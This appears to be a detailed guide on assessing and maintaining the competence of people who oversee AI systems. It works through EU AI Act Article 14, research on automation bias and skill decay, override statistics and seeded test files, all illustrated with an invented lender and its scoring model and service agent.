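Operators use an AI system, while overseers watch and correct it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who uses a mental-health chatbot while someone else monitors the conversation for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. Only the monitor has a duty to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

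The distinction between operator and overseer is easy to lose when one person does both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats user and overseer as roles rather than individuals. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is its user, and she becomes an overseer when she overrides a finding or reports a pattern of errors. Similarly, a service clerk at the lender operates the agent while it handles routine questions for her, and oversees it when she corrects a payment date or stops it at night. The competence map needs criteria for both roles, because someone who works quickly and pleasantly with the agent may never question it.

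Other employees are only operators. For example, a debt collection employee who reads the agent's summaries should know what errors they tend to contain and whom to tell, but the organisation does not rely on her to stop the agent.

### Article 14(4) as testable criteria

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. The provider must design the system accordingly, while Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign competent people to oversee it. A provider could therefore supply a lender with an excellent stop control that the lender's staff have never used.

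The article sets no standard of performance, so the lender adds its own. The lender also applies the list to the customer-service agent, although the agent is not high-risk. The numbers are invented.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Credit overseer | Agent operator |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Sorts 12 applications into those the scoring model handles well and those outside its tested range, such as applicants paid from abroad, with no more than 1 mistake | Picks out the 4 requests in 10 that the agent often gets wrong, such as dates written in words |
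| Stay aware of automation bias | Judges the same 10 files twice, some weeks apart, once with a wrong recommendation and once with none, and reaches the same decision on at least 9 | Corrects a wrong date in the 40th conversation of a shift, after 39 sound ones |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explains what a score and its listed reasons do and do not show about an applicant | Tells from the log whether the agent moved a payment or only promised to |
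| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Passes J. Marsh's test | Takes over a conversation and withdraws an unauthorised promise |
| Intervene or stop the system | Reports a suspicious pattern to a safety officer the same day | Stops the agent within ten minutes and confirms that it has stopped |

Statutes rarely mention automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but the AI Act does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. The Act asks for awareness of the bias, which is difficult to use in a competence map because a reviewer can define automation bias in a quiz and then follow the next wrong recommendation. The lender therefore tests whether a recommendation changes the reviewer's decision.

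Only the safety officers can suspend the scoring system, so no single person at the lender has all five abilities for credit scoring. The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which probably allows the lender to divide them among several people, but the map should show that at least one person on duty has each ability.

### What overseers need besides skill

The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* came out of a 2025 seminar for researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring can fail because the overseer never receives the right information, doesn't notice it, or misreads it. To intervene, she must understand the situation correctly, have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and coordinate with anyone who shares the job. She also needs an available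 action that would reduce the harm without unacceptable downsides.

Gaube and colleagues build on earlier work by Sterz and others, which Ditz and colleagues summarise as four conditions for an overseer. She must know enough about the system and the consequences of stepping in, have the power to change what happens, have control over her own actions (which fatigue or a threat can remove), and intend to do the job properly. Only some of this is a matter of skill, and the rest depends largely on the employer.

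Overseers depend partly on the supplier for information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank on a checklist for hiring systems built on other companies' models. They warn that an organisation may struggle to oversee such a system if technical information from the model's supplier is missing. A credit reviewer who sees a score of 540 and no reasons has little basis for assessing it, however skilled she is.

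Time is easier for an employer to provide, though it costs money. The ICO's *Human review*, audit guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, calls for a manageable caseload, enough time for each task, and a log of overrides with the reasons. Targets that reward speed weaken motivation and authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the principle that an override should not harm a reviewer's career when throughput is measured. If the lender paid Marsh a bonus for each file she closed, every careful override would cost her money.

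British recruitment shows what happens without these conditions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers who use automated tools to score job applicants. Most believed that their managers made the decisions, but the regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a manager has been trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the candidates marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Retaking the course would only repeat an instruction he already knows. Giving each manager fewer applications, or hiding the colour until he has read the answers, would address his behaviour.

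When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the checking to the other. The lender also has two overseers for loans above €15,000, where a second overseer countersigns Marsh's overrides. It therefore requires the second overseer to record a decision on the file before seeing Marsh's.

### Whether overseers must be experts in the task

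Human overseers need not all be domain experts. Ditz and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who can judge a single output, from people trained to detect AI failures without being experts in the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes the same distinction. An evaluator who has never approved a loan can notice that refusals doubled overnight, but deciding whether a baker's irregular income supports a loan takes someone who knows lending.

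Expertise helps a good deal when people check single outputs, but it is not a full defence against errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

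| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups performed almost equally well. An employer who tested them only on ordinary cases would have concluded that experience hardly matters, and would not have learned that even the best group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestions were incorrect.

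Other studies also suggest that people with more expertise make fewer errors when the AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on judgements about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, 66 percent of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 76 percent of the crowd workers'. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that more advanced training strongly protected against wrong estimates, though the sample was very small.

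Many experiments probably exaggerate automation bias among professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the few studies that found the bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it. Crowd workers who earn money by finishing quickly have little reason to check a prediction about a stranger. But the mammogram readers were radiologists doing a radiology task, so professional experience alone should not count as competence in the matrix.

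### Experiments with training, warnings and explanations

Doctors who review AI-written text often miss serious mistakes. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained a significant error, such as overlooking signs of a possible blood clot. Each error got past at least 65 percent of the physicians, and only one physician caught all four. Yet 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

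Incorrect AI advice can still mislead operators after 20 hours of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan whose training had covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group averaged 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group that received error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

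The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. It also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from physicians losing good advice in three cases rather than from bad advice misleading them.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

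The physicians saw both kinds of information together, so the trial does not separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely cause because it showed them where to look. However, it would fail on errors that all three rating models also make. If the lender adds such a light to its reviewers' screens, the assessment of those reviewers should include some wrong recommendations marked green.

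General warnings had less effect in the study closest to the lender's work. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some received advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Others received advice from a fair AI, with an assurance that relying on it would avoid discrimination. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice.

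The researchers paid participants according to how well a chosen applicant performed. This gave participants a financial reason to follow the discriminatory lending model, which was the more accurate of the two (91.7 against 84.5 percent). Only a few euros were at stake, so the result may not carry over exactly to a bank, but a real lender creates a similar incentive when it rewards repayment. In the follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

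Explanations have a mixed record because they can persuade people of wrong answers as well as right ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing this did not change people's decisions. Written explanations improved people's accuracy, but by making them follow the advice more, not by helping them tell good advice from bad.

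If an AI is usually right, almost any explanation tool that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average accuracy, but they will also accept more of its errors. The lender should therefore compare how its reviewers perform on the AI's wrong recommendations before and after it installs such a tool. In *AI Knows Best?*, the tutors' advantage over crowd workers was no longer statistically significant when the AI's written reasoning was the only aid.

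### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well an overseer separates wrong decisions from sound ones. The **hit rate** is the share of the system's wrong decisions that she overrides. The **false-alarm rate** is the share of its sound decisions that she overrides. An assessor needs both numbers, which is why Marsh's criterion limits wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

Suppose the scoring system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong. An overseer checks them all, catching 80 percent of the wrong decisions but also flagging 10 percent of the correct ones as wrong.

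| | Wrong decisions | Sound decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She overrides | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| She lets stand | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of her 114 overrides are right, about 14 percent. In general, with *E* wrong decisions, *S* sound ones, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*,

share of overrides that are right = hE / (hE + fS)

If every override takes effect, customers receive 102 wrong decisions (the 4 she missed and the 98 she overturned) instead of 20. Her review reduces harm only if the average error she catches would have done more than about six times as much harm as the average wrong override (98 ÷ 16). If the two do equal harm, her false-alarm rate has to stay below 1.6 percent for her review to help.

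Training her to find more errors, the usual focus, would barely help here. Even if she caught every error, only 17 percent of her overrides would be right. If she still caught 80 percent of errors but cut her false alarms to 2 percent of sound decisions, 45 percent would be right. The lender could also treat an override as a request for a second look, so that any of the 98 sound decisions she overrides is checked again before a letter goes out.

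### Why an error-rich test flatters the overseer

Marsh's test contained 8 errors in 40 files, or 20 percent, and 7 of her 8 overrides were right. If only 2 percent of the recommendations she sees at work are wrong, and her hit and false-alarm rates are the same as in the test, she would catch 17 or 18 errors in 1,000 files and overturn about 31 sound recommendations. Only 36 percent of her overrides would be right, even with her skill unchanged, because there would be many more sound recommendations for each wrong one.

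Her true false-alarm rate is also uncertain. She wrongly overrode one of the 32 files that needed no override, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 percent. At that rate, most of her overrides in live work would be mistakes.

People also behave differently when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51 percent of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

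The students were not checking an AI, so the size of the effect at the lender could be quite different. Its direction is clear enough to affect how an assessor interprets a test. In a test, Marsh knows there will be errors and looks for them. After 300 sound recommendations in a row, she may well catch a smaller share of errors than she did in the test, though she will probably raise fewer false alarms too.

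Adding reviewers does not always help. In the same data, majority votes by seven people missed more of the rare cells than individuals did, because most people made the same mistake. The lender's second overseer should therefore be able to send a file back without anyone else's agreement.

### Seeding errors in live work

The best way to find out how reviewers perform under ordinary conditions is to mix files with known answers into their normal queue. The ICO suggests a similar method it calls "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

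The lender never changes the recommendation on a real application, because a reviewer who missed the error would then refuse a real person. It follows these steps instead:

1. An evaluator builds each seeded file from a closed application and replaces every identifying detail. For a wrong refusal, he chooses a loan that the customer repaid and records her income as zero, while her payslips in the file show otherwise.
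2. He adds sound files built in the same way, so that reviewers cannot treat an unfamiliar format as a sign of an error.
3. A field that reviewers cannot see marks the file, and the software blocks any letter, payment or credit record that would follow from it.
4. Someone outside the team checks every evening that all seeded files have come back and that none has triggered an action.
5. The lender removes the results from its business statistics and from any data that the vendor uses to retrain the model.
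6. Reviewers know from the start that the queue contains seeded files, and they learn their results within a week.

The lender uses invented accounts for the customer-service agent that are not connected to the payment system. A clerk sees the agent confirm the wrong date to an invented customer, and the log records whether she corrects it.

Suppose each reviewer handles 50 referred files a week, one of which is wrong. If the lender added one seeded error and two seeded sound files to each reviewer's queue every week, it would have 20 seeded errors per reviewer in about five months. The share of errors in the queue would roughly double, from 2 to about 4 percent, but would still be far closer to normal than in Marsh's test.

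Seeding more known cases into people's work is not always better, because the feedback changes how they judge the other cases. In a field experiment on a commercial platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues mixed known images into the work of 290 users and showed them the right answer after each one. Of the unknown images, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. When 20 percent of the known images did too, users missed about 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of the others. When half of the known images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

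Accepting more false alarms in exchange for more hits may be worthwhile in cancer screening, where a false alarm leads to another test. At the lender, 49 of every 50 recommendations are sound. Feedback that raised the hit rate by ten percentage points and the false-alarm rate by five would catch two more errors in every 1,000 files but overturn 49 more sound recommendations.

### Tasks that training cannot make feasible

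A stronger criticism of human oversight is that some of its tasks are impossible, so assessing people for them only hides the problem. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, and that organisations may then blame the overseer for a design failure.

Training cannot fix a workload that is too large for one person. If a lender's AI agent holds 1,200 conversations in a night and a clerk needs a minute to check each one, checking them all takes 20 hours, but her shift lasts eight. She can respond to alarms and inspect a sample, so her competence criteria should describe that job.

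Other errors, such as a tendency to refuse too many people with irregular incomes, cannot be seen in a single case. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of the system as a whole. At the lender, the evaluators are responsible for systemic oversight.

Omissions are a harder case. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns AI-drafted legal documents, argues that nobody can find a missing precedent by reading the draft, because nothing in it points to what is absent. The reviewer would have to repeat the research. This seems right for a reviewer who has only the draft. But the physicians who edited replies to patients also had the patients' messages, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that they caught omissions about as often as errors. They caught only a quarter to a third of either, but the comparison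 suggests that reviewers can find omissions when they have the source material. A credit reviewer should therefore see the applicant's documents as well as the system's summary.

People are bad at watching passively for long periods, as the 2018 crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, illustrated. They also tend to defer more to an output when it is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Both problems get worse with AI agents that take many steps on their own. For systems of several interacting agents, Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible and point to limits built in before release. The lender's cap of 50 payment changes an hour is one such limit, and it applies whether or not anyone is monitoring the system.

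The criticism does not justify dismissing oversight altogether. Case-specific warnings improved physicians' performance, and automation bias is weaker when experts do their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability, all of which an employer can change. In consumer lending, a research project at the Berlin institute HIIG found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases, so the lender's system should refer those cases to its reviewers.

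An organisation can check whether a review task is feasible before it trains anyone. The lender gives its three best reviewers a set of files seeded with errors, with unlimited time and the same information as the other reviewers. If these three find only half of the errors, a course is unlikely to enable the other seventeen to find more.

### When a failed assessment should change the task

Organisations usually respond to a failed assessment by sending the person on a course. This makes sense when one reviewer fails and her colleagues pass, but when many people fail in the same way, the task or the system is the more likely cause.

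| What the assessor finds | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer fails and the others pass | A gap in her knowledge or practice | Training and supervised reviews |
| Most reviewers miss the same kind of error | The screen hides or misstates something | Correct the display, or have software flag the case |
| Reviewers pass with ample time but fail at normal pace | Too many files | A smaller caseload or fewer referrals |
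| Reviewers see the AI's answer and stop looking | The order of work | Hide the recommendation until they record their own view |
| Reviewers write down doubts but do not override | Targets, or fear of blame | Remove the penalty and clarify their authority |
| The best reviewers fail with unlimited time | The task is not feasible | Move the check elsewhere, limit the system or withdraw it |

Hiding the recommendation is one of several methods that make people think before they accept advice. Mishra and colleagues note that such methods reduce over-reliance but require more effort, so the lender would have to allow more time per file.

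Suppose eleven of the twenty reviewers fail the longer credit test, and nine of those eleven miss the same errors, in which the data feed recorded a missing income as zero. Their screen shows "€0" both for these applicants and for people with no income. If the reviewers were trained to catch these errors, all twenty would have to remember the problem on every file for years. Changing the screen to show "not stated" for missing incomes takes an afternoon and means they no longer have to, and the engineers can then correct the feed. The reviewers still take a new test afterwards, because a changed screen can mislead them in new ways.

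Until the correction is ready, the lender needs another way to make decisions. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual processing, and on how long it can be used. If the lender reviewed every application manually, the queue would grow by 160 a day. After five working days, 800 people would be waiting, which is more than three days' work for all twenty reviewers. The lender therefore has to decide beforehand which applications it would stop accepting.

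## Assigning work, closing gaps and reassessing

A competence map makes work safer only if managers use it to decide who does what. At the lender, team leaders fill each rota with people whose rows are valid for the activity and follow any restrictions in those rows. HSE recommends assigning people only to work they have passed an assessment for. Each person should also know which activities they may do, in what context, with how much supervision and until when.

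HSE wants staff to have the power to refuse work within the competence management system's scope if they have not been assessed as competent to do it. The Office of Rail and Road adds that a refusal should not count against them, even when no one else is available. For example, if a manager asks J. Marsh to decide on a €60,000 business loan on the last day of the quarter, she can decline because her row in the competence map covers only personal loans up to €30,000. If a stand-in has not passed the assessment for part of a colleague's job, a competent supervisor has to check that part of the work and take responsibility for it.

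HSE inspectors ask whether a site gives staff and contractors only work they are competent to do, or supervises them while they learn. The lender can answer by comparing the rota for any past night with the rows that were valid that night.

Under the rail guidance, people stop doing an activity when their assessment expires and resume only after passing a new one. The lender's software enforces this for credit overrides by withdrawing access on the expiry date. The agent's stop control is an exception. It keeps working for every service clerk, because stopping the agent clumsily is better than being unable to stop it. But a clerk with an expired assessment does not count as cover on the rota.

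### Minor and major shortfalls

HSE allows people with minor shortfalls to work under precautions, but does not set a threshold for "minor". The lender counts a shortfall as minor if a precaution would catch the person's mistake before it did serious harm. A clerk who takes 13 minutes to stop the agent instead of ten has a minor shortfall, and can work nights alongside a colleague who has passed. If a clerk closes the chat window and believes she has stopped the agent, the shortfall is major, and the lender takes her off the night rota that day because nobody would notice her mistake at 3 a.m.

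Shortfalls also appear between assessments. HSE suggests looking for them in supervisors' observations, repeated mistakes, incident investigations, and reports from people who feel out of practice. It advises care in linking these findings to appraisals, so that the system does not become a way of penalising staff. A clerk is unlikely to admit that she has forgotten a procedure if she expects to lose her bonus for it.

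The right remedy for poor performance at work, as for a failed assessment, depends on the cause. The possible causes HSE lists include commercial pressure, poor leadership, faulty equipment, illness, and failures of the competence system itself, such as unclear criteria. If the person was not at fault, the record should make that clear.

### Five ways to close a gap

Suppose two clerks leave the lender, and nobody on the Sunday night shift has passed the drill for stopping the agent. The lender has five options, with invented times:

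| Option | Time needed | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train current staff | Four weeks | They already know the customers and the agent | Takes them away from other work, and some may still fail |
| Hire | Four months | Adds capacity as well as skill | A recruit knows the trade but not this agent's faults |
| Contract out | Six weeks | Quick access to people who already work nights | The lender remains responsible, and the contractor may leave |
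| Redesign the task | One day | Works whoever is on duty | Customers lose a service, or an automatic limit needs upkeep |
| Withdraw the system | One hour | Ends the exposure completely | Customers and staff lose all the benefit |

Training works reasonably well on average. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) combined 122 results covering 15,627 people and found that training improved behaviour at work by 0.62 standard deviations. If performance is normally distributed, that would put the average trained person ahead of about 73 percent of untrained people. Some trained people would still fall below a pass mark, so the lender has to assess them all after training.

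An employer can include a contractor's staff in its own competence map or confirm that the contractor has an effective competence system. HSE accepts either approach, or a mixture. The Office of Rail and Road says that the employer, as the client, must take ultimate responsibility either way.

Redesign deserves more attention than it usually gets. HSE asks organisations to consider reducing their dependence on competence when they first list their activities, before they assess anyone. The lender immediately removes the agent's permission to move payments on Sunday nights, so no one is needed to stop it from moving them. The lender trains two clerks over the next four weeks and restores the permission after both have passed. If the agent could do serious harm even without the permission, the lender would have to stop using the agent on Sunday nights until both clerks had passed.

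### Why percentage complete is a poor measure

Managers often track a competence map by the percentage of required assessments that people have passed. At the lender, the two AI safety officers may suspend the credit-scoring system, and both have passed the drill, so the matrix shows 100 percent for this activity. But both work from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday. A week has 168 hours, so the share with a competent person at work is

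40 / 168 ≈ 24%

A fault that begins at 5 p.m. on Friday could continue for 64 hours before either officer returns. Few applications arrive at night, so the uncovered 76 percent of the week carries less than 76 percent of the risk, but the percentage in the matrix does not show the gap in coverage. The lender noticed it only when L. Brandt's restriction required a safety officer to be reachable at all times.

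Separate shifts would raise the coverage to 48 percent, but nobody could replace an officer who fell ill. Keeping one person at work around the clock takes at least 4.2 people (168 ÷ 40), or about five allowing for holidays. An on-call rota is cheaper, but it works only if the person on call can suspend the system within 15 minutes of an alarm. The lender therefore repeats the drill at night, with the officers at home and using their own access.

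With only two people, each would be on call for half the year, so the lender adds its three evaluators to the list. The activity immediately falls from 100 to 40 percent complete, because only two of the five people have passed the drill. The system is no less safe than before, but a manager with a target for percentage complete would have a reason to leave the evaluators off the list.

For activities that someone must be able to do at short notice, the lender now reports the hours covered and how many people could be absent before an hour goes uncovered.

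### How quickly unused skills fade

People who pass a drill but never use the skill will lose some of it. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores are normally distributed, the average person would by then do worse than about 92 percent of people who had just finished training. People lost more skill on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more accuracy than speed. About 88 percent of the results came from laboratory studies, so skills may fade at a different rate at work.

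*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills that involve some movement. Without use, people lost half of their initial gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gain in speed after about 13 months. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month.

These figures fit an emergency stop only loosely, because recognising the fault is harder than operating the control. But they suggest that a yearly drill is too infrequent for a skill nobody uses between drills. At 0.08 standard deviations a month, a clerk would lose about 0.96 between yearly drills and 0.24 between quarterly ones. The lender chooses quarterly drills for the agent's stop control. It runs them during a night shift with the real alarm, because Arthur and colleagues found less loss when the later test resembled the training conditions.

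Marsh overrides recommendations every week, so this kind of fading is not a concern for her, but she risks relying on the system for part of the thinking.

### Whether working with AI erodes skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

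Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but the drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

A comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a signal from a single study, open to confounding. The Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about the study. The reply appeared alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

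Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
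|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. However, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss among the Norwegians may have worn off. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish fall.

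A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies also seems reassuring. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) disputes that reading, noting that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, which would be a serious problem but a different one from losing skill. The study also did not assign patients at random.

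The studies make it plausible that people who work with AI lose some of their unaided skill, but do not show how much they lose or for how long. Even less is known about people who learn a job with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that AI helped these endoscopists detect more adenomas. Its priority for further research is how using AI affects their later performance without it.

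van de Sande and colleagues argue that people who hand part of a task to a reliable tool may simply put their attention to better use elsewhere. In their view, this becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs if the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

The lender does need reviewers who can judge applications without the scoring system, because a safety officer could suspend it. The twenty reviewers would then have to judge 240 applications a day without a score. The lender therefore hides the recommendation on one file in ten and records those results separately.

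On the other files, having reviewers record their own view first may also help preserve their skill. *Borrowed or kept?* gives some support for this. Twenty minutes after a writing session in its experiment, people told to adopt an AI's output reasoned worse without the AI than people who had never used it. People who had to commit to their own position first showed no such deficit. The experiment covered only one session, so it cannot show what happens over months of work.

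### What should trigger reassessment

Organisations often reassess functional safety competence on long, fixed cycles. STFC's *Training and Competency Requirements* (2023), the rules of a British research organisation, calls for a competence review at least every five years for people who design, test or maintain safety systems. Operators also need a review after a major change or a significant period without operating the system.

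A five-year cycle is far too long for AI, though it may suit a shutdown valve that works the same way throughout. An assessment from late December 2021 would still be valid in early December 2026, although it would predate the release of ChatGPT by almost a year. In 2026 alone, the supplier replaced the model behind the lender's agent three times. Interface's top tier combines a yearly review with reassessment after system changes, and the lender does the same for all 86 people in its matrix.

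| Trigger | Example | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Version 5 of the scoring model | Tests reviewers on cases that versions 4 and 5 score differently |
| New tool or permission | The agent may now waive late fees | Writes a criterion and adds a drill before granting the permission |
| New group of affected people | The first loans to students | Tests reviewers on students' applications |
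| Incident | A clerk fails to stop the agent in time | Finds the cause, then reassesses the clerk on that activity if her competence may have contributed |
| Long absence | A reviewer returns from seven months of parental leave | Reassesses her before she overrides alone |
| Change in a colleague's role | Marsh's countersigner moves to another team | Checks that someone else can countersign |

The Office of Rail and Road lets each organisation decide what counts as a long absence, but wants a written rationale for how often people are reassessed. The lender chooses three months for emergency stops and six for credit overrides, and notes that research on fading skills only roughly supports these figures.

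The lender reassesses its reviewers while version 5 is still in shadow mode, because if it waited for the release, it might have no one to oversee the new version. It tests them on cases where the two versions disagree. A briefing and a short test are enough if the versions make the same kinds of error, but the reviewers take the full test if version 5 makes new kinds.

This depends on knowing that the model has changed, and a supplier may not announce every update. So the evaluators run the same 200 invented conversations through the customer-service agent every week and investigate when its answers change.

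### The effort in a year

According to HSE, the right amount of effort depends on an organisation's size as well as the risk. The table compares the lender with the nine-person credit broker whose chatbot only answers questions. Both firms are invented, as are the figures, which are in working days per year.

| Work | Broker | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records and rotas up to date | 1.5 | 110 |
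| Preparing cases and assessing people | 1 | 120 |
| Staff time in tests and drills | 2 | 303 |
| Checks after system changes | 1 | 60 |
| Yearly review by senior managers | 0.5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **6** | **597** |

The lender's total equals almost three full-time posts, or about one day per employee. The credit reviewers' test accounts for 200 of the 303 days of staff time, because each of the twenty reviewers needs two weeks to review 100 files at normal pace. After the first year, the seeded files already in the reviewers' queues could replace most of that test.

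At the broker, two people edit the chatbot's instructions and approve each other's edits. Both take a half-day test, which an outside assessor marks. Twice a year, all nine staff practise switching the chatbot off. The records fit on one page, but someone still has to update them when a colleague leaves.

HSE's inspectors warn that sites often give training too few resources and may not treat competence as a continuing activity. The yearly review can help correct this because it involves people who control the budget. HSE suggests that they look at failures to perform, changes inside and outside the organisation, audit results, and whether earlier actions worked. The lender's managers must also decide whether to pay for the on-call rota. If they refuse, they must switch the scoring system off whenever both safety officers are away.

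## How a complete matrix can hide missing competence

On 25 September 1998 a heat exchanger at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, cracked open and released a cloud of gas, which caught fire. Two employees died, eight were injured, and the state of Victoria lost its natural gas supply for some weeks. According to the coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, pumps that circulated hot oil had stopped that morning. Without the oil, the exchanger cooled from its usual temperature of about 100°C to as low as −48°C, which made its steel brittle. It broke when operators restarted the pumps and hot oil reached the cold steel.

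Wright and colleagues recount that Esso had tested its operators during their training and coached those who gave wrong answers. After coaching an operator, the assessor asked whether he now understood, and ticked the item off if he said yes. Operators told the inquiry that it took courage to say no. One test question was about the action of a valve, and operators knew that the right answer was to prevent "thermal damage", a phrase they had taken from the training manual without knowing what it meant.

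Wright and colleagues write that operators had been trained on the danger of cold, brittle metal, but the Royal Commission that investigated the accident found that no programme had covered the loss of hot oil or the conditions that could make a vessel brittle. On either account, a manager who looked only at the ticks in the matrix would have seen nothing wrong.

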